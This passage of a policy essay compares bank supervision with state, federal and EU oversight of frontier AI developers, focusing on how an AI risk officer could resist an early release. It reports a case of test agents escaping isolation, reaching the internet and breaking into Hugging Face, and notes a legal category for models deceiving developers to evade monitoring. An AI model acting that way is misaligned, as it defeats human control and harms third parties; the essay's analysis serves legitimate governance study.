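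The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks, runs the new AI office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at an AI security company.

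DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office also receives incident reports, but it can't impose the larger fines. The attorney general, Letitia James, can sue for those, and in November she set up a unit to do so, which was still hiring. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), so it will have to divide its time between those laws and safety frameworks.

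A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in New York without a current disclosure statement, which lists its main owners, its addresses and three contacts. Like a bank's charter, the statement is a condition of operating, but the New York State Legislature's registration section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains no criteria for turning a developer away and no power to revoke a registration. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

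Large developers share DIGIT's costs, which should make it easier for the office to hire because it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. But the fees cover only the cost of administering the act, so they can't pay for a team of resident examiners unless the act allows for one.

### Can New York examine a developer?

In January 2026 the law firm Jones Walker predicted that AI developers would face "similar examination intensity" to what New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) applies to financial firms' cybersecurity. The firm told developers to expect detailed document requests, comprehensive reviews and consent orders that change how they operate (*New York's RAISE Act*, National Law Review, 2026).

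The final text, which Hochul signed two months later, doesn't support that prediction. The New York State Legislature gave DIGIT no power to enter a developer's offices, read its files, question its staff or order it to fix anything. The developer's three contacts must receive DIGIT's inquiries, but the act sets no penalty for an unhelpful reply, though a materially false answer about severe risks could be a violation. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They have to keep the full version for five years, but the act doesn't entitle DIGIT to see it.

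DFS can examine banks because other state laws let it. It might argue that one of its general powers covers AI developers, but a developer would probably challenge that in court. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but that is different from a routine examination, which requires no suspicion.

The state is also opening a center to test advanced AI systems, with the help of a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). The RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers to give the center their unreleased models.

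DIGIT's best chance of learning more is its power to make rules. It may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, and may consider further reporting requirements. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these could cover what happened after an incident. California's agency has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

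The office also decides what goes into the disclosure statement. It could try to make developers name their AI risk officer there and say whom the officer reports to. Developers must file again whenever this information changes materially, so a chief executive who removed the officer would have to tell the bank regulator. DIGIT might also ask for a report whenever a release goes ahead over the officer's objection. Courts might not accept such a broad reading of the act, and DIGIT hasn't said it wants one. But rules like these would fit into the act much more easily than inspections, which are neither reporting nor publication.

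DIGIT would probably learn less from forms, even good ones, than from a visit, judging by Beyhaghi and colleagues' comparison of on-site and off-site bank examinations.

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 would have given an AI risk officer more support. According to Jones Walker, it required developers to put named senior staff in charge of compliance and to undergo yearly independent audits. It banned retaliation against employees who reported dangers, and it banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final act has none of these provisions, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

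### What New York will hear about, and when

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require that somebody has died or been hurt, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

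The RAISE Act's reporting requirement could leave out incidents as serious as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Under the act, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company, and its lawyers could argue that escaping from a test isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it.

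The quarterly reports may be more useful. In them, large developers must give DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Narayan points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. So DIGIT could learn about a model's dangers months before the public can use it. The summaries are confidential, like a bank's examination ratings, though DIGIT can pass them to the attorney general and other government bodies.

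But the developer writes the summary, and DIGIT can only read it and send an inquiry. A bank examiner who reads that the risk function was satisfied can ask to see that function's memos.

### A safety framework the company has to follow

The RAISE Act helps an AI risk officer most by making the company's own safety framework binding. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reviews safeguards before a release, and which internal governance practices ensure this is done. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow its framework. California's law has a similar rule.

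If Anthropic's framework requires the officer's approval for a release, the officer can now say that it would be illegal for the chief executive to go ahead without it. Before 2026, doing so would have breached only company policy.

The officer can also object to what the company publishes. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the release date, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the officer has warned in a memo that testers haven't ruled out that the model could help with biological weapons, a summary that omits this could be a violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but the memo would make good faith harder to prove.

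The company can still change the framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A chief executive can therefore legally remove the officer's sign-off, but the change would be public. Anthropic already explains its changes, so the rule would add little there, though it may matter more at a company that would rather not explain them.

Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. It is hard to catch a developer breaking a vague framework, and the act doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Developers may also put as little as they can into the document the law covers. OpenAI already has a separate framework for its legal obligations, so an officer at such a company would have to check which document contains a promise before calling a breach of it illegal.

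The fines are small. For a developer that barely counts as large, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about half an hour. If it would lose $100 million in sales by waiting two months for the officer's tests, it wouldn't wait even if it were certain to be fined $3 million. By comparison, the OCC fined a single risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, $10 million, though it later dropped the fine.

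Fines for several violations could add up, and a company might lose customers if news spread that it had broken its own safety rules. The news might also help people who sue it for negligence. The RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue over violations, but it doesn't change their existing legal rights. A chief executive may worry more about these effects than about the fine itself. Smaller developers have less to worry about because, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements, the act doesn't provide for enforcement against them over false statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes.

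### California protects the people who assess risks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to register or create an AI office inside a financial regulator. New York copied most of the law's rules on frameworks and public reports.

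Unlike New York's act, SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits the AI risk officer and the officer's staff almost exactly. The ban protects them when they report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

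An employee can make the report to a person with authority over them instead of to the government, so an officer's objection to the chief executive may be protected. If the officer then loses the job and shows in court that the objection contributed to the loss, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed the officer anyway. The officer can also recover legal fees.

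In the March 1 dispute, SB 53 might not protect the officer for requesting two more months of tests, because an unfinished test isn't clearly a specific and substantial danger. The officer is in a stronger position if Anthropic's framework says the company will finish these tests before a release. Skipping them would then violate SB 53, which took effect in 2026, and the officer could warn the chief executive that an officer fired for pointing this out can sue.

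A large developer must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and share the reports and its responses with directors at least quarterly. Anthropic's board gets such updates under the company's own policy, but the company can no longer legally stop them.

Bank rules call for directors to approve a CRO's removal in advance. An officer at an AI developer in California can sue after being removed, but the case may take years, and someone else decides on releases in the meantime. US bank employees also have their own whistleblower law, which protects them when they report possible violations to a banking agency.

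The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, as Davis Polk correctly notes, but a general New York labor law protects employees who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public health or safety. Because the RAISE Act makes it a violation for a company to ignore its own framework, it should indirectly widen what AI employees can safely report. In September 2026, James's office pointed tech workers to a portal for such reports. The labor law isn't written for risk officers, though, and they may find it harder to tell in advance whether it covers them.

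### Illinois will send in auditors

Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to requiring routine examinations than any other state AI law. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year. An AI risk officer will then be able to tell the chief executive that an outside auditor will come whether or not anything goes wrong, which is a large part of what a bank's CRO gets from the examination cycle.

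Unlike a supervisor, an auditor has to rely on someone else to act on its report. Auditors who depend on developers for future work would also have a reason to go easy on them. The same concern applied when HBOS had its own auditor investigate Paul Moore's allegations.

If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The audits would help an officer more if the auditors could read objections and ask what became of them.

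California may follow. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for companies that develop the most advanced models, StateScoop reported.

### The federal threat to the state laws

A chief executive could answer any of these arguments by saying that the state law may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a single "minimally burdensome" national policy. A White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

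An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. Jones Walker expected lawsuits to argue that New York's law interferes with commerce between states, or that it violates free speech by forcing developers to publish safety information. It expected the lawsuits to take years and not to stop enforcement in January 2027. Under the RAISE Act, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so developers might still have to send DIGIT their confidential reports even if a court rejected the duty to publish.

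Congress could do more damage to the state laws because it could override them all at once. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that its effort to do so had stalled by June 2026 and that states went on passing narrower laws. A bill that would override state rules was still a discussion draft in November. If it passed, an AI risk officer might no longer be able to argue that ignoring the framework is illegal, and could perhaps also lose some of California's protection against dismissal.

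### Europe has the stronger powers

US federal law can't preempt the EU's AI Act, which applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. The act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach this threshold. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

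These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for this, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can then require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

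Of the four laws, only this one clearly lets an authority order a developer to correct a dangerous model. But the Commission doesn't examine developers routinely. It has no teams stationed at them and no yearly examination cycle, so a chief executive may reasonably guess that it will look closely only after something has gone wrong.

The EU's maximum fine is also much larger than New York's. For the developer with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a single violation. If overruling the officer gains the company $100 million, the expected fine would exceed that gain once the chance of paying the EU maximum rose above about 7%. The Commission may well impose less than the maximum, and there are no past fines on these models to judge by.

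The act doesn't require an AI risk officer. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 comes much closer. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with responsibility for risk.

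That chapter resembles banks' three lines of defence. A developer satisfies the code if a board committee or another independent body is in charge of oversight and a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitors risk management. The code's example of such an executive is a chief risk officer.

The code also covers several things that a chief executive could otherwise take away. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, to give those who assess risks enough independence, and to avoid incentives for excessive risk-taking. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, so this protection no longer depends only on the code.

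The code leaves the choice of officer to the company. UK bank supervisors can interview candidates, but nobody at the Commission does, and the company doesn't have to tell a supervisor why the last officer left. A promise of enough computing power is also hard to enforce, because the developer will usually know better than the Commission how much is enough.

An AI risk officer at a company that signed the EU's code of practice can still make a stronger case by citing EU rules than by citing New York law. Signatories normally give the Commission a report on a new model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it in the EU. In the March 1 dispute, the officer could say that the Commission will receive this report, can ask for the memo behind it, and can order the company to pull the model if the missing test turns out to matter. The Commission had no power to request the memo or order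 a withdrawal until August 2026.

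## Proposals: rebuilding supervision and its financial backing for AI

The European Commission can demand a memo in which an AI risk officer objected to a release, but no examiners visit AI developers every year to look for such memos, as they do at banks. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change that. They differ on whether the examiners should work for the government and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

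### Supervision as a condition of training

Wills would start by having a legislature ban developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. A developer that refused to cooperate could then lose its permission to train new models.

Supervision could begin with developers sending regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. If something in a report looked worrying, supervisors could ask for more documents or sit in on internal meetings. They would also learn about models that a company uses internally but hasn't announced. At first, supervisors might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license.

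In the March 1 dispute, such a supervisor could ask the AI risk officer why the biological weapons tests were unfinished, then tell the company to wait. Or the supervisor might allow a release to only a few customers while testing continues. These options make the threat of intervention more believable, because a chief executive may doubt that an official would revoke a license over one missing test.

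Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a high bar for giving officials so much discretion. Governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, if the aim matters more than the risks of official discretion, and if supervision could actually achieve it. Wills thinks AI meets this standard, but he lists several drawbacks:

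- Supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions.
- They may become too deferential to the companies they oversee.
- Companies may not know what they have to do to comply.
- Overzealous supervisors may hold back useful products.
- Their job may expand to lesser risks, which would burden companies and distract from the serious ones.
- Hackers may attack supervisors to get at the companies' secrets.

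The hardest part of his standard to meet is the requirement that supervision could work. A bank examiner knows what a careless property loan looks like, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. The lack of a measure also makes it hard to write good fixed rules, so it doesn't clearly favor the alternatives to supervision.

A threshold based on the computing used in training would miss some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI, for example more than $1 billion a year on research and development. They point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many leading models at math and coding but was almost certainly below the computing threshold in a California bill.

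Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI with banking and medicine, and think it is more like banking. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer might, for instance, quietly abolish an internal safeguard against theft or sabotage. Rules about the properties of models wouldn't cover this, but a supervisor of the whole company could ask about it, and about what had happened to the risk officer.

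A spending threshold would spare small companies and leave the government with only five to ten US developers to supervise. But it would miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, so a supervisor would need some power to add companies below the threshold.

### Government examiners or licensed auditors

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. Teams like these get frequent reports, meet the bank's staff regularly and learn how that bank works. They mostly check how the bank manages its risks, and they look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. A similar team at an AI developer might repeat a safety test whose result surprised them.

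Continuous supervision would be especially useful between releases, when developers use their newest models internally and the risks can change within weeks. It would also help a cautious risk officer, who could mention a worry in passing to an examiner they talk to every few weeks, long before it justified a formal complaint.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed teams like these in its August 2026 paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Some federal staff would test models, while an oversight team modeled on the Federal Reserve's would examine each developer's safety practices. The testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, and the oversight team could find that a company had never tested for the threshold.

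The examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. The regulator could change the standards but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before. The AI risk officer could then cite a requirement that the company didn't write and can't relax.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would rely more on private auditors. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would license private organizations to audit large developers. Trahan's office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

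In July the two sponsors introduced the part on AI safety as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee in September. Under the bill, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their frameworks and governance are good enough.

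The yearly audit would have to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had replaced its risk officer twice in a year, or that the officer had learned about a release from news reports. The developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the Commerce Department and the attorney general.

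### The case against a central regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for private oversight. Ball worries that everyone with an interest in AI would lobby a single federal regulator. AI companies might win lenient rules, while doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might press the regulator to slow AI down because it threatens their incomes. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

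Ball also doubts that a government agency could keep up. AI overseers will probably need to use advanced AI themselves, and agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also underfund them. Ball points out that the agency that enforces chip export controls lacks funding and relies on outdated computer systems, even though its work is important and has bipartisan support. Companies might also hesitate to tell an agency things it could later use against them.

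Ball proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies. Each would write its own standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he made the proposal, later welcomed the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license competing auditors.

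Competition lets developers choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove the legal protection from all its members at once. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax body. But if most developers had joined the same body, revoking its license would remove protection from most of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball also wants to reserve this power for serious misconduct, so a body could be fairly lenient without much danger of losing its license.

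The FRONTIER Act handles this better. An organization would lose its license if models it had verified didn't reach an acceptable level of safety, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This would give the organization a strong reason to ask the risk officer what is wrong and write down the answer. However, the earlier draft would have made auditors immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. ARI would give auditors such protection only while the government is also examining the developer.

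### Can the government find and keep good examiners?

Ball's doubts about money and expertise are reasonable, but the number of people needed is small. Twenty examiners at each of five developers would be 100 people, who would cost $50 million a year even at an average of $500,000 each. Congress appropriated $15 million for CAISI. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The $100 million would also have to cover CAISI's other work, and Congress could authorize it without ever providing it. Fees from developers would be more dependable if they could be used for examinations, but the FRONTIER Act's registration fees could pay only for running the registration system.

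Some of the best researchers will still earn far more at the companies. But examiners only need to understand the tests well enough to notice when the company skipped one or explained away a bad result, which doesn't require being able to build a leading model. The risk officer can help them notice these problems. Wills also thinks some people will accept lower pay in return for public service and real authority over decisions.

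Private auditors would need the same scarce experts. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that because there are about five leading developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private auditing industry. ARI expects the government to need help later if it has to examine more developers, more often and for more kinds of risk. ARI would therefore let licensed auditors take over some checks once there are enough of them.

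Good examiners may still grow too close to the companies. ARI would rotate both examiners and private auditors and restrict job moves between them and the developers. But each new team would have to learn how the company works, and the risk officer would have to win its trust. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That share can't be very low in such a small market. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, so losing one would hurt it financially.

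If Congress pays for it, a government team at first looks like the better backer for an AI risk officer, because the officer can be fairly sure that the developer didn't choose the team and can't replace it.

### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government evaluate the most capable models before the public can use them. CAISI would have to do this once it had enough expertise. It could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The model's developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded.

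This could help an officer who agreed with CAISI, because the chief executive would have to reject the officer's advice in public. But if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without findings. As Khan argues, the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had too few staff in February, the officer in the March 1 dispute might get no help.

OpenAI also wants yearly audits of developers' governance and a federal law that replaces state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the state laws could disappear before the government has methods for the new evaluations. Risk officers would then lose the legal arguments that state laws now give them, with little to replace them.

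Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests. A risk officer could then warn the chief executive that the government would stop the model, whereas under OpenAI's plan the officer could warn only of an embarrassing report.

Under ARI's proposal, the government could also issue emergency orders to halt development or a release. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That wouldn't help much on March 1, because nobody has finished checking whether the model is dangerous, and the officer has no evidence that it is.

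Another part of ARI's plan fits the dispute better. Developers would have to include the conditions for stopping a release in their frameworks, and if people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company should halt until they resolved the disagreement. ARI doesn't specify whose disagreement would count, but if the risk officer's did, the officer would have a temporary veto.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary on BillTrack50. PolicyRisk puts the maximum penalties for violating such an order at a $10 million fine and ten years in prison, and the prison term would worry executives much more.

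In ordinary cases, the bill's safety standard would leave more room for argument. It treats protection against catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A product head could therefore answer the officer's objection with a higher estimate of the benefits, and an auditor would have to decide who was right.

Officials can also block releases without any of these arrangements. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Such interventions may stop a dangerous model, but they don't help a risk officer much, because an officer who doesn't know the criteria can't tell the chief executive what the government will object to. The chief executive may then conclude that the company needs better lobbying.

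### What the risk officer would gain

A bank supervisor helps the CRO by asking why the previous CRO left, talking to the current one without the chief executive present, making the board respond to findings, and punishing managers who ignored a warning. None of the AI proposals includes all four.

| Proposal | Notice that the officer has left | Private meetings | Findings the board must answer | Penalty for overriding a written objection |
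|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | No set rule, but supervisors could ask | Supervisors could interview staff at all levels | No set rule, but supervisors could require changes | At the supervisor's discretion |
| ARI | Developers must name an officer, with no set rule on removal | Likely during examinations | The government could enforce its findings, but no rule mentions the board | Only if the override broke the framework or federal standards |
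| OpenAI | None | Possible during audits | The company must publish its response to CAISI's findings | None for the override itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration lists contacts, but not the officer | Auditors get access to staff | Auditors recommend corrections to the company and the government | Up to $1 million a day if the override broke the framework |
| Ball | Up to each private body | Up to each private body | Up to each private body | Possible loss of legal protection |

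Notice of removal would be the easiest to add. A law could require the company to tell the regulator within a few days that the officer had left, and could entitle the officer to an exit interview with the examiner. The chief executive could still fire the officer, but only after the examiner had heard the officer's account.

A penalty for overriding a written objection is harder to design. If every override led to a fine, the officer would effectively have a veto, and no one could correct an officer who was wrong. Officers who feared blame might also object to everything. A better rule would let management go ahead only after the directors had voted and sent their reasons to the supervisor, with a fine for skipping this step. The supervisor could enforce this rule without knowing whether the model was safe. For example, if the chief executive wanted to release a model before tests of whether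 it could help make a biological weapon were finished, a majority of directors would have to sign the decision.

Ball's plan would have mixed effects on such objections. A developer would lose its legal protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and an ignored memo could help prove that it had. But a developer that was only ordinarily careless would stay protected against claims over customers' misuse, so the officer could no longer warn that the memo might help victims of that misuse win in court.

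### What a bank supervisor gets from capital rules and deposit insurance

Bank supervisors can also rely on two financial tools. One is capital requirements, which give them a number to enforce. If a bank needs 8% equity and has 7%, the supervisor doesn't have to prove that anyone made a careless loan.

Deposit insurance gives the supervisor a benefit it can withdraw. Most banks couldn't survive long without it, because customers would move their savings elsewhere. The FDIC rarely has to withdraw it, and the possibility alone makes its other demands more persuasive. The insurer also loses money when a bank fails, so it has its own reason to look for problems.

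An AI regulator could set a financial requirement for developers, but it would be hard to find a measure that rises with the risk. A bank's capital requirement increases when the bank makes more property loans, but an AI developer's revenue, spending and computing power stay the same when it skips a safety test. A regulator could instead sort models into risk classes and require more money for the higher ones, but someone would have to judge each model first. The requirement would then depend on the kind of difficult judgments that bank supervisors can partly avoid by using capital requirements.

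### Insurance, bonds and reserves

**Compulsory liability insurance** would come closest to a deposit insurer with its own money at stake. An insurer could inspect the developer, talk to the risk officer and charge less when the tests were thorough. The company couldn't legally release a model the insurer refused to cover. The risk officer could tell the chief executive how much a decision would cost in premiums, much as a bank's CRO can say how much capital a decision would require.

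But this works only if the insurer can estimate the risk without a record of past catastrophes. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance could make them less careful. Insurers might also refuse to cover anyone. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the US insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day care providers and local governments struggled to get affordable cover, or any cover at all.

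Insurance also gives developers too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds the policy limit. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Two more months of testing would halve that chance but cost the company $100 million in sales. If victims could collect only from the insurance, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would lose $50 million by waiting, although waiting would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion. The policy would have to cover more than $20 billion before the premium alone made waiting worthwhile, and insurers may not be willing to sell that much.

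**Reserves** are money that a company must keep available to pay for harm. They could stop a developer from spending everything on computing power and leaving nothing for victims. But they would change little at a company as rich as Anthropic unless they also prevented it from spending its money. Reserves help victims only if the company is liable, and they run out if the harm exceeds the amount set aside.

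A **bond** is money that a company deposits in advance and can lose. If the company loses it only after causing harm, a bond has the same limit as a reserve, though victims may get paid sooner. But the law could make the company forfeit the bond for breaking a rule, such as releasing a model before finishing the tests its framework requires. The incentive to follow the rule would then be the same whether the harm was $1 billion or $1 trillion. If the company gains $100 million by skipping the tests and has a 50% chance of getting caught, a bond of more than $200 million makes skipping them unprofitable on average.

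A bond that an AI company would forfeit for breaking rules would help its risk officer more than a large insurance policy would, because the officer could say exactly which decision would lose the company its money. The bond works much like a fine, except that the government already holds the cash. It also requires examiners to find violations, since the company won't report that it skipped a test.

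Another option is to compensate victims from a public fund, paid for by a levy on developers. Ball cites estimates that victims get about half of the money awarded in US injury lawsuits, while the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% to them. A fund could therefore be a better way to pay for moderate harm. But careful and careless developers would pay the same flat levy, so it would give the officer no new argument for caution.

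### Benefits that a government could withdraw

Government contracts are the simplest benefit to withdraw. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using advanced AI systems that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation, and avoid buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. If a developer earned $1 billion a year from such contracts, it wouldn't risk them to gain $100 million from an early release.

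The size of the harm doesn't matter here either, because the developer loses the contracts even if nothing goes wrong. But OpenAI's plan would require only that a model be evaluated, so the developer could ignore the results and keep its contracts. A developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers would have little to lose, and an agency that depended on a model might be reluctant to give it up. Officials could also use contracts to punish a company for political reasons, so the conditions should be written into law.

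Losing access to computing power would be a stronger threat, because no developer can train a leading model without it. Data centers and chips are also easier to find than software. Ball mentions the idea of a computing reserve that the government would use to adjust the supply of computing power, somewhat as a central bank does with money. But he doubts that restrictions would work well inside the United States. Chips that monitored what people ran on them would create security weaknesses and could let the government spy on users, and some developers would look for ways around them.

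He is more positive about offering faster federal permits for data centers that agree to strict security. This would be a useful bargain, but it would give the government little long-term influence, because the developer benefits only once, when it builds the data center, whereas a bank needs deposit insurance every day. To keep its influence, the government would have to offer something developers need continuously, such as the right to keep using the data center for the largest training runs.

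The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes is closer to deposit insurance, because developers would want it every year and could lose it. Like deposit insurance, it creates moral hazard. ARI rejects any such protection for developers, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection.

As a possible compromise, Ball suggests protecting developers from liability only up to a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would value this protection because it would spare them many ordinary lawsuits, but they would remain liable for disasters. The regulator would still have a valued protection it could withdraw, but this wouldn't solve the problem of a disaster that costs more than the company has.

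Permission to train, which Wills would make conditional on supervision, is probably the best replacement for deposit insurance. Every leading developer needs it, and losing it would hurt a developer regardless of how much harm resulted. For the threat to be believable in a dispute over two months of tests, supervisors would need smaller penalties, such as a temporary limit on the next training run.

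### What AI developers can copy from banks

Developers could copy several protections for CROs within weeks and at almost no cost. A board could require its own approval before anyone removes the risk officer or cuts the officer's pay. It could also meet the officer regularly without the chief executive, announce when the officer leaves, and decide in advance what happens if the officer and chief executive disagree about a release. If a company put these rules in its safety framework, state law would oblige it to follow them until it published a change. The company could also promise outside auditors a private conversation with the officer. The main burden would fall on the chief executive, who would find it harder to remove a critic.

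Developers can withdraw most of these promises, so the parts meant to work against the company's wishes need a statute. These include the right to read internal files and question staff, findings that the directors must answer, orders to delay a release, and fees to fund examiners. A statute would also have to deal with secrecy. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require yearly auditors to read sensitive documents on the premises, without taking notes or copies. This would protect trade secrets and make auditors less attractive to hackers, but an auditor who couldn't keep a copy of the officer's memo might later have trouble proving what it said. Letting the auditor seal a copy and leave it at the company would be safer.

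Secrecy can also hide weak supervision, as it does in banking. To make leniency easier to notice, an AI supervisor could publish, without naming companies, how many of the risk officers' objections it had reviewed, how often management went ahead anyway, and how often the supervisor stepped in. With only five developers, readers might guess which one a figure referred to, so the supervisor might have to delay publishing some figures for a year or two.

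Legislation cannot create decades of loss data, or a capital ratio that rises when an AI developer takes more risk. AI also has no counterpart to closing a failed bank, where the FDIC can move insured deposits to another bank and customers can often use their money on the next business day. A bank examiner can do a lot of good by reading the CRO's objection a few months after the loans were made. An AI examiner would often have to read the risk officer's objection before a model is released, because users keep whatever they learn from it.
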